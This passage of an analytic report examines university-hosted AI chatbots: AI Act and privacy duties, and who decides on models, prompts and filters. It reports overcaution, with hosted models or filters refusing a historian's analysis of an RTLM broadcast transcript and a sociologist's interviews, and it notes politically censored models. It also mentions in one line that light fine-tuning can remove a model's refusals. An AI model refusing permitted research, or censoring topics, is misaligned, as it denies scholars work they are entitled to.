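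The levels define what employees may enter, much as Münster's classification does, but they are less useful for what people write about themselves. A student in crisis will not consult a data classification guide, so the 90-day record may contain details as sensitive as anything in P4. UC San Diego restricts system logs to authorised staff and removes personal identifiers from the tools it uses for analysis.

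No general American law matches the GDPR's duty to collect as little personal data as possible. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives students the right to see their education records, and it generally prevents universities that receive federal education funding from disclosing those records without consent. An education record is one that directly relates to a student and is maintained by the university or someone acting for it. A chat saved under a student's name could qualify. FERPA has an exception for health and safety emergencies, so it would not stop a university from showing a credible threat to the police.

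Public-records law, by contrast, can require a university to disclose what its service stores. Under the California Public Records Act, anyone can ask the University of California for records of its business. Exemptions cover much student and personal information, but an administrator's conversation with TritonGPT about a contract or a hiring policy might have to be released. A researcher may see that as a reason to store nothing, but a journalist could reply that public officials who draft decisions with a chatbot should not be able to choose one that keeps no record.

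## The EU AI Act: when a hosting university takes on a provider's duties

European universities that host a model must follow the EU AI Act as well as the GDPR. Like older EU laws on machinery and toys, the Act places most duties on whoever makes a product and fewer on whoever uses it. A university that buys access to ChatGPT is a user, but one that downloads a model's weights, adds a chat page and puts its own name on the page may count as a maker, even though it didn't train the model.

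### Provider and deployer

Article 3 of the Act defines the roles of provider and deployer, and one body can hold both. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then, under its own name, places it on the market or, if it is a system, puts it into service. This applies whether or not the provider charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

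DFN, the association that runs Germany's research network, explained in a January note that providers and deployers have different duties because they can reduce different risks (DFN, 2026). The developer of an admissions system can test it and document its weaknesses before anyone uses it, but only the university using it can choose a competent person to supervise it. DFN adds that "putting into service" includes purely internal use, so requiring a login for its chatbot doesn't exempt a university from the provider's role.

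The German text of the Act calls the deployer *Betreiber*, which is also the everyday word for anyone who runs a service. ITM's *New legal opinion on AI law and universities published*, an English summary from a law institute in Münster, discusses whether universities are "operators or providers", with "operators" in place of "deployers". A computing centre that calls itself the *Betreiber* of a chatbot may legally be its provider as well.

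The opinion behind that summary, Hoeren (2025), *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen* ("Legal opinion on the significance of the European AI Act for universities"), is the most detailed German analysis for universities. It answers questions that universities in North Rhine-Westphalia and legal advisers in other states helped to collect. Much depends on Hoeren's distinction between a model and a system. The model is the trained algorithm alone, which an ordinary user cannot use. A system also includes the parts people need to use the model, such as a chat page, and perhaps a content filter. Hoeren concludes that contracts cannot transfer roles under the Act from one body to another, because the facts determine who holds them, as they do for controllers and processors under the GDPR.

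### An unchanged model behind the university's chat page

Suppose a university's computing centre downloads Qwen, loads it into vLLM, connects Open WebUI and gives the service the university's name. On Hoeren's reasoning, the university is the provider of the system but not of the model, which Alibaba developed. It counts as the system's provider because nobody could use the weights until it added the other parts. It is also the deployer, because it decides who may use the system and can withdraw access.

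A university that runs only a gateway may have a different role. If a vendor's service already has enough components to count as a system, a university that just connects its members to it is only a deployer. Hosting a model locally, which eases a university's data protection problems, can therefore add to its duties under the AI Act. Hoeren leaves particular services to be classified case by case. The operator of a hybrid such as Nebula could be the provider of the systems built on its local models and only a deployer of the rest.

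Hoeren's reading seems right for most self-hosted services, though only the courts can settle it. Neither Open WebUI nor a model's weights are an AI system on their own, and the university creates one by combining them, even if a computing centre might object that installing two free programs is hardly "developing" anything. Hoeren accepts that a university can run a finished outside tool on its own servers without becoming its provider.

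Horn (2025) was less sure in *KI-Verordnung* ("AI Regulation"), a set of slides for university staff. One row in a table of roles covers universities that give their members access to general-purpose models through an API or offer these models under their own name. Horn classed them as "Betreiber/Anbieter?" ("deployer/provider?"). The question mark is reasonable because the row combines cases that Hoeren would separate.

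Some of the uncertainty comes from putting the university's name on the system. Under Article 25, a body that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. Hoeren considers this irrelevant to a general chatbot such as RWTHgpt, which is not high-risk unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose. Some legal commentators think the restriction to high-risk systems is a drafting mistake, but Hoeren sees no sign of one. DFN's January note includes the restriction when explaining the rule but omits it from the closing advice to universities, probably for brevity. The name still matters under Article 3 if the university has also developed the system.

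When one centre serves many universities, Hoeren would treat the centre as the provider of any system it has built and each university as a deployer. By that reasoning, GWDG is the provider of Chat AI for the models it hosts, and Duisburg-Essen is a deployer. Paderborn is harder to classify because it accesses GWDG's models through its own chat page. Its role depends on whether GWDG supplies it with a model or with something that already counts as a system.

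It is also debatable whether a university is the deployer when students use the chatbot, since they choose their own questions and may be using it for personal purposes. In *Hochschulen im Kontext von Anbieter- und Betreiberpflichten* ("Universities in the context of provider and deployer duties"), a guide from Karlsruhe, Hoeren cites Spehn (2025) and calls the status of such use unclear. But Hoeren thinks the answer makes no difference, because the exception for personal use depends on the purpose of whoever is in overall charge, and a university's purpose in offering students a chatbot is not personal.

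### Duties for an ordinary chatbot

A provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (Article 50(1)). A page labelled "AI chat" should be enough. The provider must also mark the output as artificially generated in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible (Article 50(2)).

Text is awkward to mark because a hidden label disappears when someone copies the words into an email. A host controls the software that picks each word, so it could build a statistical pattern into its choices. But this may change the answers slightly, which a researcher studying the model's wording would not want. Horn lists exceptions for help with standard editing and for output that does not substantially alter the user's input. Those would cover correcting a student's grammar but not writing an essay from a one-line request.

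A deployer must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A university press office that meets both conditions doesn't have to label such text.

Under Article 4, providers and deployers must ensure that their staff know enough about AI to use it competently. On Hoeren's reading, a link to a voluntary course does not satisfy this duty, and a university may have to order employees to attend training. A short session can suffice, and nobody needs a certificate. The university owes students training only if it requires them to use the tool. Hoeren argues that a wider duty would discourage universities from giving students access, which would leave the students less competent. Horn notes that a breach carries no fine but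 could count as a lack of care if someone misuses the system and causes damage. Both wrote before the EU amended the Act in 2026, so a university should check the current wording of Article 4 before planning its courses.

The Act's exemptions for open-source software remove few of these duties. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under Article 50. A chatbot falls under Article 50 because people converse with it. Article 53(2) exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, which may leave the university with less information about the model it has downloaded.

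### Adding a system prompt and a document search

A self-hosting university is already the system's provider, so adding a system prompt does not change its role. Adding one could matter more for a university that began as the deployer of a vendor's system. The Act has no express rule for altering a system that is not high-risk either before or after the change. Hoeren reasons by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems and asks whether the alteration creates a relevant risk that the original provider's compliance no longer covers.

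Few system prompts would do that. An instruction to be brief, or to give hints instead of solutions, creates no such risk. An instruction to pose as a human adviser and deny being a machine might create one, because the vendor's design would no longer ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The university would then have to meet the transparency duty as a provider. GWDG's example of a difficult railway interviewer is harmless by comparison, since the user sets up the role-play and knows a model is playing the part.

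It is less clear whether adding document search makes a university a provider. Hoeren was asked directly about this and about universities' "own GPTs" (assistants with stored instructions), but gave a general test instead of a verdict on either. Under that test, adding essential new components can make a university a provider, while software with a clearly separate function may remain outside the system. An index of lecture notes fits both descriptions, because it is a separate program but the passages it finds go into the same text as the student's question and shape the answer. For an assistant that only explains the notes, the classification makes only a modest difference, because even a provider would have only the transparency and training duties of an ordinary chatbot.

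### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. DFN counts this as developing. A university that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a general-purpose model as well as of a system. As a model provider, it would have to keep technical documentation, inform those who build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties would cover only the university's own changes, so it would not have to document earlier work by Meta or Alibaba.

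Hoeren would treat the university as the provider of a new model if its fine-tuning makes the original documentation or training summary out of date. This test is easy to meet, because almost any new training data makes a summary of the old data incomplete.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider, as an indicative rule, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training computation is commonly estimated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If a university retrains all the parameters, *N* is the same for both, so only the number of tokens matters. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the university would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Training it on 100 million tokens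 of lecture notes and regulations would use one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

If the university cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of 10²³ operations. This applies to models without systemic risk ("systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable models). A model with 70 billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 80 billion tokens, far more text than a course assistant needs. Few universities will exceed either threshold unless they train a model from scratch, as the Swiss institutes did with Apertus.

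The Commission's rule is the safer guide, because the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. However, Horn quotes the Commission's warning that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The rule measures computation, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A research group can remove most of a model's trained refusals with very little training. The modified model would behave very differently from the original, but the training would fall far below the threshold. The university would still be responsible for the system around the model, but under the Commission's approach it would not have to document a new model.

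### Grading and admissions

Annex III lists four educational uses as high-risk: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests. Under Article 25, a university that changes a general chatbot's purpose to grading or admissions becomes the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of who supplied the chatbot. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could use it for grading.

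For a university that builds its own admissions tool on a hosted model, the main duties in Horn's slides and DFN's notes divide as follows:

| Task | As provider | As deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting | Write technical documentation and instructions; register the system in an EU database | Follow the instructions; keep the automatic logs for at least six months |
| Testing | Manage risks and quality; check data, accuracy and security; complete a conformity assessment | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use; use suitable input data |
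| Overseeing | Build in ways to understand, override and stop the system | Appoint people with the skill and authority to do so |
| Informing | Give deployers the information they need | Tell applicants that AI is involved and explain its role on request |

In a September note, DFN (2026) says that supervisors must check the system's decisions rather than simply approving them, and that they need both competence and authority. For sensitive decisions, some lawyers want supervisors to write down why they agree with the system. Keeping logs for six months would also be a change for services that store as little as possible, so a university would probably need to run an admissions tool separately from its chatbot.

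Universities are more likely to use a model to suggest grades than to award them. DFN (2025) considers fully automated grading largely ruled out in Germany because marking requires judgement, which administrative law does not allow a machine to exercise. Using a model to support a human examiner is probably lawful, but DFN treats systems intended for assessing students as high-risk, with all the duties that follow.

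Hoeren takes a more lenient view. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare an assessment. Hoeren applies this to a non-binding grade suggestion, as long as the examiner questions it critically and makes the final decision. A tired examiner with 200 scripts may not question each suggestion, and the exemption would then rest on a description of the work that is no longer true.

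Schöbel (2025), in *Die KI-VO und Compliance-Anforderungen für die deutsche Hochschullandschaft* ("The AI Act and compliance requirements for German higher education"), notes that the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people. Profiling broadly means automatically evaluating personal characteristics from personal data, and scoring a named student's exam could well count as profiling. Hoeren's answer on grade suggestions does not address profiling, so a university would need further advice before relying on it. Horn adds that only a provider may claim the exemption, and that the provider must document and register its reasons.

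Hoeren places optional self-study tools and advice on choosing a degree outside Annex III, because nobody else uses the result to make a decision about the student. Karlsruhe's Socratic tutor would therefore not be high-risk, although Annex III does cover evaluations that steer someone's learning. If the tutor's scores determined which course a student could take next, the university would need to reconsider this classification.

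### A lecturer who grades without permission

Lawyers disagree about who becomes the provider if a lecturer starts grading with the campus chatbot without asking anyone. Horn says it is the lecturer. Hoeren thinks a single prompt is not enough, but attributes repeated and systematic grading by employees to the university, which can give them instructions. DFN thinks an employee's unauthorised change of purpose should generally not count against the employer if the employer can prove it took precautions such as clear instructions. As of January 2026, no court had decided the question.

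Hoeren and DFN differ less than they first appear to, since on both readings a university is reasonably safe if it forbids grading and follows up on signs of it, but not if it knows about the practice and ignores it. Horn's answer puts a heavy burden on lecturers, who can hardly carry out a conformity assessment by themselves.

Students could also use the chatbot for high-risk purposes. Hoeren thinks the university does enough if its usage terms forbid this, because it cannot direct or monitor students as it can employees. But the students must learn of the ban, so standard terms that nobody reads are not enough.

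Utrecht and Paderborn's bans on grading with their chatbots are hard to enforce, but they help to show that the universities never intended the chatbots for a high-risk purpose. A short notice on the chat page would show this better than a clause in the middle of the terms.

### Running the model only for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. DFN explains that the research need not be about AI, so a historian's project can qualify. Article 2(8) exempts AI research, testing and development before a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

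The word "sole" excludes most campus services from the research exemption. DFN reads it to mean that a system used for both research and teaching loses the exemption altogether, even while a researcher is using it. DFN bases its distinction between research and teaching on EU law, which treats research as the methodical creation of new knowledge and teaching as passing that knowledge on. Schöbel applies the same rule to university administration but also wrote DFN's notes on the Act, so the two sources are not fully independent. Spehn separately examines whether the research exemption can extend to teaching.

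Hoeren also reads the exemption narrowly, as depending on the intended use. A project that plans to turn its prototype into a campus service, or thinks it might, therefore cannot claim the exemption at first and give it up later. Article 2(8) keeps the prototype outside the Act during development, but the Act applies once people start using it for its intended purpose.

The University of Münster could not claim the exemption for all of uniGPT, even if research projects account for most of its traffic, because students and administrators use it too.

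A research group could run a separate copy for one project. Even then there is some doubt, because Alibaba did not develop Qwen solely for research. The better view is probably that the group has developed its own research-only system around the model, but the Act's wording leaves room for argument.

Most groups would gain little from the separation, since it would spare them only the modest duties that apply to an ordinary chatbot. It could benefit education researchers who want to test automated grading on old exam scripts. They would avoid the high-risk duties as long as the scores had no effect on real students and nobody planned to use the system for actual grading. The GDPR would still apply to the scripts.

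### Dates and fines

Guidance from before the summer of 2026 often gives dates that are now wrong. Horn's slides, for example, put the high-risk duties in August 2027. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. With its changes, the dates that matter most to a university are these:

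- **2 February 2025:** the first prohibitions and the duty to train staff.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50.
- **2 December 2026:** machine-readable marking for generative systems that were already on the market before August, and two new prohibitions.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems in education and employment.

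SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the general application date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, so a campus chatbot has to meet the transparency rules now. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date for education and mentions a grace period for some older high-risk systems. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on transparency and on which systems are high-risk. The high-risk guidelines could help resolve the dispute over grade suggestions.

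A German state university may face no fine for breaking these rules. In December 2025, Schöbel described a draft law that would exempt public bodies, including state universities, from fines, but not private ones. Schöbel doubted that EU law permits this. The GDPR lets member states decide "whether and to what extent" authorities can fine public bodies, but the Act lets them decide only "to what extent", which suggests that it may not allow a complete exemption. Under the draft, authorities could still make unannounced inspections and order product recalls.

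### No list of refusals

The Act now prohibits ten practices, up from eight, including subliminal manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, inferring people's emotions in educational institutions. It has no general list of topics that a chatbot must decline. An operator must ensure that its service isn't used for the prohibited practices, which may require a filter or a technical restriction. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, which may affect what a model refuses when a university hosts it.

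Within those limits, the university could comply with the Act using a filter that blocks the historian's RTLM transcript, or using no filter. As the provider, it has to make sure the historian knows a machine is answering, but it must decide for itself whether the machine should analyse the broadcast. The Act does not specify who at the university should make that decision.

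## Who decides inside the university

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies which part of a university chooses the model or writes its default prompt. University leaders, data protection officers, academic senates, staff councils, teachers and students all have some claim to take part in these decisions. In practice the computing centre makes most of them, often because the service could not start until somebody did.

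### The computing centre

The University of Mainz's *University’s AI Chat Models Updated* (2026) announced in August that the computing centre had activated two new language models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6 35B. Users could explore them until the end of September. The centre would then probably update or replace them shortly before the semester, and would later tell users which versions it had picked. A lecturer who tested an assistant on one of these models over the summer might have to repeat the tests in October.

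Aachen's computing centre also decides who gets which model. RWTH Aachen's *New Models Available for Employees and Students (v1.16.0)* (2026) lists four new models for employees and three for students, who did not get GPT-5.3. The same update removed five models for employees, including Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that a research project might well have depended on.

Computing centres have so much power partly because other bodies often haven't set clear rules. At the Delft workshop, Ahmed and colleagues heard that researchers, teachers and students already use language models, although rules on permitted uses, data and extra review are often unclear or missing. One description of the result was "everybody is doing everything". Eindhoven University of Technology was an exception. Its technical and policy staff wrote an AI framework together, which helped people adopt it.

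Blablador shows how such a gap arises. When a service is largely one person's work, that person presumably picks the models and writes the prompts too, and there is little point in setting up a committee to supervise an experiment. But the service may gain thousands of users before anyone reconsiders who makes these decisions. The workshop participants could not say who should act on feedback about a model's quality, how long an operator should support each model, or who is liable for harmful uses.

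### University leaders and the data protection officer

Leaders can make rules binding on the whole university, and they control the budget. On 12 August 2025, after a one-year trial, the executive board at Bremen adopted conditions for using Chat AI. Use is voluntary, and members may not use the service for profiling or automated grading (University of Bremen, 2025). The conditions govern users but not the default prompt or the choice of model, because GWDG in Göttingen sets those.

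Under the GDPR, the data protection officer advises the university, monitors its compliance and must be free from instructions. The university remains responsible for the decision, so the officer has no formal veto. Few leaders would launch a service against the officer's written advice, though, so the officer has considerable influence over logging and external models. Ahmed and colleagues recommend involving data protection experts early when research or teaching uses sensitive data. Those experts have much less to contribute on whether a model should analyse a genocide broadcast.

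### Staff councils

Employees of German public universities elect a staff council, and management needs the council's agreement on certain matters, a right called co-determination. State laws differ in detail, but these matters generally include technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A chatbot that records who used it and when probably counts as such a system even if nobody plans to check on anyone, since courts usually ask what a system could be used for.

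The two sides often settle such matters in a binding service agreement (*Dienstvereinbarung*). GWDG keeps usage records for a year. An agreement on a campus chatbot could shorten that period, bar managers from using the records to assess staff, and guarantee training.

A case from private industry suggests that hosting strengthens the council's position. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. One reason was that the employer could not see what they did there. Universities host models largely to protect privacy, but a university that runs its own service holds the usage records, so it needs the council's agreement more than one that leaves employees to use private accounts.

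Staff councils are poorly suited to handling disputes about research because they don't represent students, and several states exclude professors from the laws that govern the councils. The sociologist whose interviews the filter rejected might therefore have no council to turn to. Bremen's conditions don't mention the staff council, although the university may have a separate agreement with it.

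### Academic bodies, teachers and students

Professors have a stronger claim to decide on a setting when it affects research or teaching. In 1973, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that they must have half the votes in university bodies on matters that directly concern teaching, and more than half on research. People could argue about whether a default prompt directly concerns either, but a filter that keeps a sociologist's interviews from the model affects research fairly directly.

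Individual teachers have more say than any senate over how a course assistant behaves, because they usually write its system prompt. For exams, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology leaves the decision to the responsible examination officials. Students can usually choose a model and sometimes write a prompt for their own conversations, but this gives them no influence over the list of models or the filter.

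In the United States, the 1966 statement on university government from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) gives the faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum and methods of instruction. The AAUP applies this principle to AI and other teaching software, but its survey suggests that many universities do not.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) invited 5,000 randomly selected members to take a survey in December 2024. About 500 members from nearly 200 campuses replied within two weeks, and 71% of them said that administrations overwhelmingly lead decisions and initiatives on AI. Random selection makes the survey more reliable than an open web poll, but about 90% of those invited did not answer, and members with a grievance had more reason to reply. The AAUP also campaigns for faculty governance, so its members may judge administrations more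 harshly than other academics would.

The AAUP acknowledges that the results may not represent its membership or American academics in general. The report also gives the share of respondents who said AI had made academic freedom worse as 40% in one passage and 20% in another, without explaining the difference. The survey is good evidence that many academics feel left out, but it can't establish how many universities exclude them. It also covered educational technology of all kinds, most of which universities buy.

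### The committee the AAUP wants

The AAUP recommends a committee of faculty, staff and students, with each group electing its own members. The committee would have access to every stage of procurement, press for an assessment before the university buys anything and receive money for continuing evaluations. It would also need some means of enforcement, such as an agreement that the university will cancel a contract if the committee finds a product harmful or unhelpful.

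The power to cancel a supply contract is of little use with a self-hosted model, because a university that downloads free weights has no such contract. The equivalent would be the power to have a model removed, a filter category switched off or a default prompt published. The AAUP also wants vendors to carry insurance and pay for harm their products cause. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss and Qwen3, disclaims the developer's liability almost entirely, so a university that hosts these models will probably have to cover such costs itself.

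In the Delft workshop's more tentative proposal, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a board or similar body may be needed to move services from innovation to standardisation, especially for uses with "reputational or institutional risk". They don't specify who should sit on it or whether its members should be elected. A board that concentrates on reputation could easily become another source of caution, since press coverage of a chatbot quoting RTLM would embarrass the university.

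### San Diego's named owners

UC San Diego requires every campus service built on its AI platform to have a named team and a named owner, who states whom the service is for, what it does and how people will review its results. Supported applications use a single gateway that gives access only to approved models. A prototype can run on its author's workstation, but an application must move to more closely managed hosting as more people rely on it or as it handles more data.

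The main advantage is that someone is answerable. If the assistant on a department's website gives applicants the wrong deadline, its owner can correct the source or the instructions without calling a meeting. The owner defines what the service does, so presumably the owner can also change its default prompt.

The university's account of the platform refers repeatedly to approved models but does not identify who approves them, who can remove them, or who would hear a complaint about a refusal. The historian could presumably write to TritonGPT's owner, but that person would be judging a complaint about their own service. Naming an owner usefully shows managers whom to hold responsible, but it gives users no right of appeal.

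### Four universities and Göttingen's defaults

Bremen, Marburg, Duisburg-Essen and Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) all offer Chat AI, and GWDG's AI team updates its list of models. According to GWDG's *Available Models*, the team chooses models based on user demand, cost and benchmark performance. The four benchmarks listed there test programming, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, but not needless refusals or political slant.

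In late November 2026, six of the ten chat models GWDG hosted itself came from Alibaba. GWDG's model list warns users that DeepSeek's models may censor topics sensitive to the Chinese government, but it gives no limitation for any of Alibaba's Qwen models, although researchers found a feature for alignment with that government in Qwen3 as well. The University of Duisburg-Essen repeats the DeepSeek warning and refers its members to GWDG's list for current information, so they see no limitation for Qwen either.

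GWDG consults its users. When it made the chat page open source in 2024, it promised "community governance" in *Introducing the Chat AI Open Source Community*, with collective decisions on direction, features and resources. It holds online meetings about once a month that anyone can attend without registering, and users vote on models in the weeks before each meeting.

GWDG's *AI Community Meeting* (2026) gives the results of the January vote, which had 157 participants. They could choose one large model to replace DeepSeek R1:

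| Choice | Votes |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20 |
| No preference | 32 |

Mistral won with support from 49% of the 85 people who expressed a preference, or 27% of all participants. GWDG then added eight models and removed eight, but the slides show vote counts for only this one replacement. One of the added models, GLM-4.7, was not among the three candidates.

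In February, GWDG confirmed that it had made all these changes. It postponed GLM-5, which needed twice the resources of GLM-4.7 and ran more slowly. By April the limits were tighter, and GWDG told users that it could not meet everyone's demands at once because some new models need expensive hardware and staff have to test each replacement. It said it would prioritize stability and reliability over offering the newest models quickly.

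This was a sensible priority, and GWDG explained it openly. Yet by late November the list no longer included Mistral Large 3, which had won the January vote, or Apertus, the Swiss model with a published charter. GWDG had added both in the same round. A researcher who began a project on either in February had to switch models within ten months. In July, GWDG still described voting as the normal procedure, but the votes evidently don't determine how long a model stays available.

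Budget limits can also override consultation. GWDG's *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability* (2024) announced that most users outside Lower Saxony would lose the OpenAI models on 24 May 2024 because the centre's budget for external services was limited. Their universities could sign a contract and pay for access. Marburg University's computing centre now pays for a monthly quota, which may run out. The *Fact sheet* from TUHH's teaching centre lists the OpenAI models as excluded.

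Universities that offer a service run by another institution don't always describe it accurately. Marburg warns its members that OpenAI reserves the right to train on their input, while GWDG states that nobody trains models on conversations with either internal or external models. Duisburg-Essen still lists Qwen 2.5 Coder and Codestral 22B as examples of coding models, although GWDG had removed both by February.

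Users can override some defaults by setting their own system prompt, but a prompt cannot reliably undo trained refusals. GWDG's claim in *Upgrading Chat AI (formerly LLM Service)* that this gives users "unlimited control over the model's responses" is therefore too optimistic. Universities can change more than users can. Safenreider, of GWDG's AI service centre KISSKI, notes that institutions can host Chat AI's page themselves and that HAWKI connects to GWDG's models by default. A university that hosts its own interface can write the default prompt and hide models it dislikes, but it cannot keep a model that GWDG has retired.

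### A complaint from Bremen

If the historian works in Bremen and a model on Chat AI declines to analyse the RTLM transcript, the quickest remedies are to switch models or to explain in the system prompt that the transcript is a historical source. University of Bremen's *ChatAI* shows users how to switch models and edit the system prompt, and neither needs anyone's permission.

If that fails, the historian can write to Bremen's central email address for inquiries about generative AI or contact GWDG's general support service. Neither the university's conditions nor GWDG's FAQ describes a procedure for complaints about refusals. Bremen's staff could forward the complaint but not change the model. GWDG could replace it, though probably not for one historian. The historian could also raise the matter at a monthly meeting and hope that enough others share the concern.

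Users are worse off with an external model. GWDG warns that Microsoft's system may mistake a legitimate request for attempted misuse and log it, and that users cannot object to the logging. Because GWDG forwards requests without the user's identity, Microsoft would not know whose complaint it was considering.

### SURF and its public values

SURF is piloting the AI Hub, a Dutch national service that runs publicly available models in SURF's own data centre. Access is mainly through an API, so a university or research group that builds a chat page on the service would probably write the default prompt, as with Münster's separate applications.

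Ahmed and colleagues cite SURF's emphasis on public values, including transparency, as an example of principles that can affect which models a service offers. Users can appeal to such principles in a way they can't appeal to a benchmark score, but someone has to turn the principles into a test. If transparency requires a developer to publish its training data, Apertus would pass and most of GWDG's catalogue would fail. If it requires only published weights and a clear licence, almost any open-weight model would pass. This choice matters more than the principle, and Ahmed and colleagues do not describe who at SURF makes it.

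They also discuss letting programs request a model by an alias, such as "large general model", instead of its exact name. The operator could then replace the model without breaking anyone's software. This is convenient for a chatbot, but it gives the operator another decision that users may not notice. A researcher who needs repeatable results should use the exact name.

The three arrangements compare as follows, with inferences marked "presumably":

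| Decision | UC San Diego | Chat AI | SURF's AI Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a default prompt | Presumably the service's owner | Presumably GWDG for everyone; users can override it for models GWDG hosts | Presumably whoever builds the chat page |
| Remove a model | The account of the platform names nobody | GWDG, sometimes after a vote | Presumably SURF; Ahmed and colleagues name no responsible body |
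| Hear a complaint about a refusal | The account of the platform names nobody | General support at GWDG or a local contact; the FAQ has no specific procedure | Ahmed and colleagues describe no procedure |

### Experts or an elected committee

The need for quick decisions is a reason to leave them to the computing centre. GWDG replaced eight models between two monthly meetings, and a committee that met once a term could not have examined them all. When Texas extended its list of prohibited developers in January 2026, an operator there might have had to withdraw a model within days. Elected members could hardly debate every such change, and users would suffer if a broken model stayed online until they did.

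Technical experts also know things a committee would have to learn, such as how much memory a model needs and whether a new version of the serving software is stable. But some questions need other kinds of expertise. GWDG could not have learned from its benchmarks whether a model handles hate speech in historical sources, but a historian could have found out in an afternoon. A counsellor is better placed than an engineer to judge how a chatbot should answer a student in crisis.

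The best argument for elections is legitimacy. A computing centre has no mandate to decide which lawful subjects scholars may discuss with a model, and 157 people who happened to vote can give it only a weak one. Open votes favour enthusiasts who have time to follow new releases. They may also neglect small groups, such as the few sinologists who care more about political censorship than programming ability. An elected committee can share these faults, especially when turnout is low, but its members must at least answer to people who did not attend the meeting.

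The best division would leave hardware, routine model changes and urgent repairs to the computing centre. The committee would decide matters that change less often, including the filter's categories, the default prompt, what data the service records and how much notice users get before a model is removed. In an emergency, the centre could act first and explain its action within a week, and the committee could reverse it.

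Complaints about refusals should go to the operator first, because software faults or a poor choice of model will be the cause of many of them. A user who disagrees with the operator's answer could then appeal to a few committee members, including someone from a related field. In Germany, if the committee's decisions on research were binding, professors would need the share of votes that the Constitutional Court requires.

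A shared service needs more than one university's committee, since a committee in Bremen has no authority over Göttingen. *Souveräne KI-Infrastrukturen an Hochschulen* ("Sovereign AI infrastructure at universities"; Reckzeh-Stein, 2025) summarises expert hearings on this kind of cooperation. The experts doubted that any university could build and run everything alone, and several criticised the lack of joint decision-making bodies in Germany's federal system. Some of them run shared services themselves, so their enthusiasm for cooperation is unsurprising, but the historian would still run into the lack of joint bodies they describe.

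The universities that use Chat AI could each send an elected representative to a joint committee with a say over Chat AI's default prompts, its criteria for choosing models and the notice it gives before removing them. GWDG would lose some freedom, and the universities would probably have to contribute money and staff in return. Until such a committee exists, Bremen can ask GWDG for a change, host its own chat page or pay for another service.
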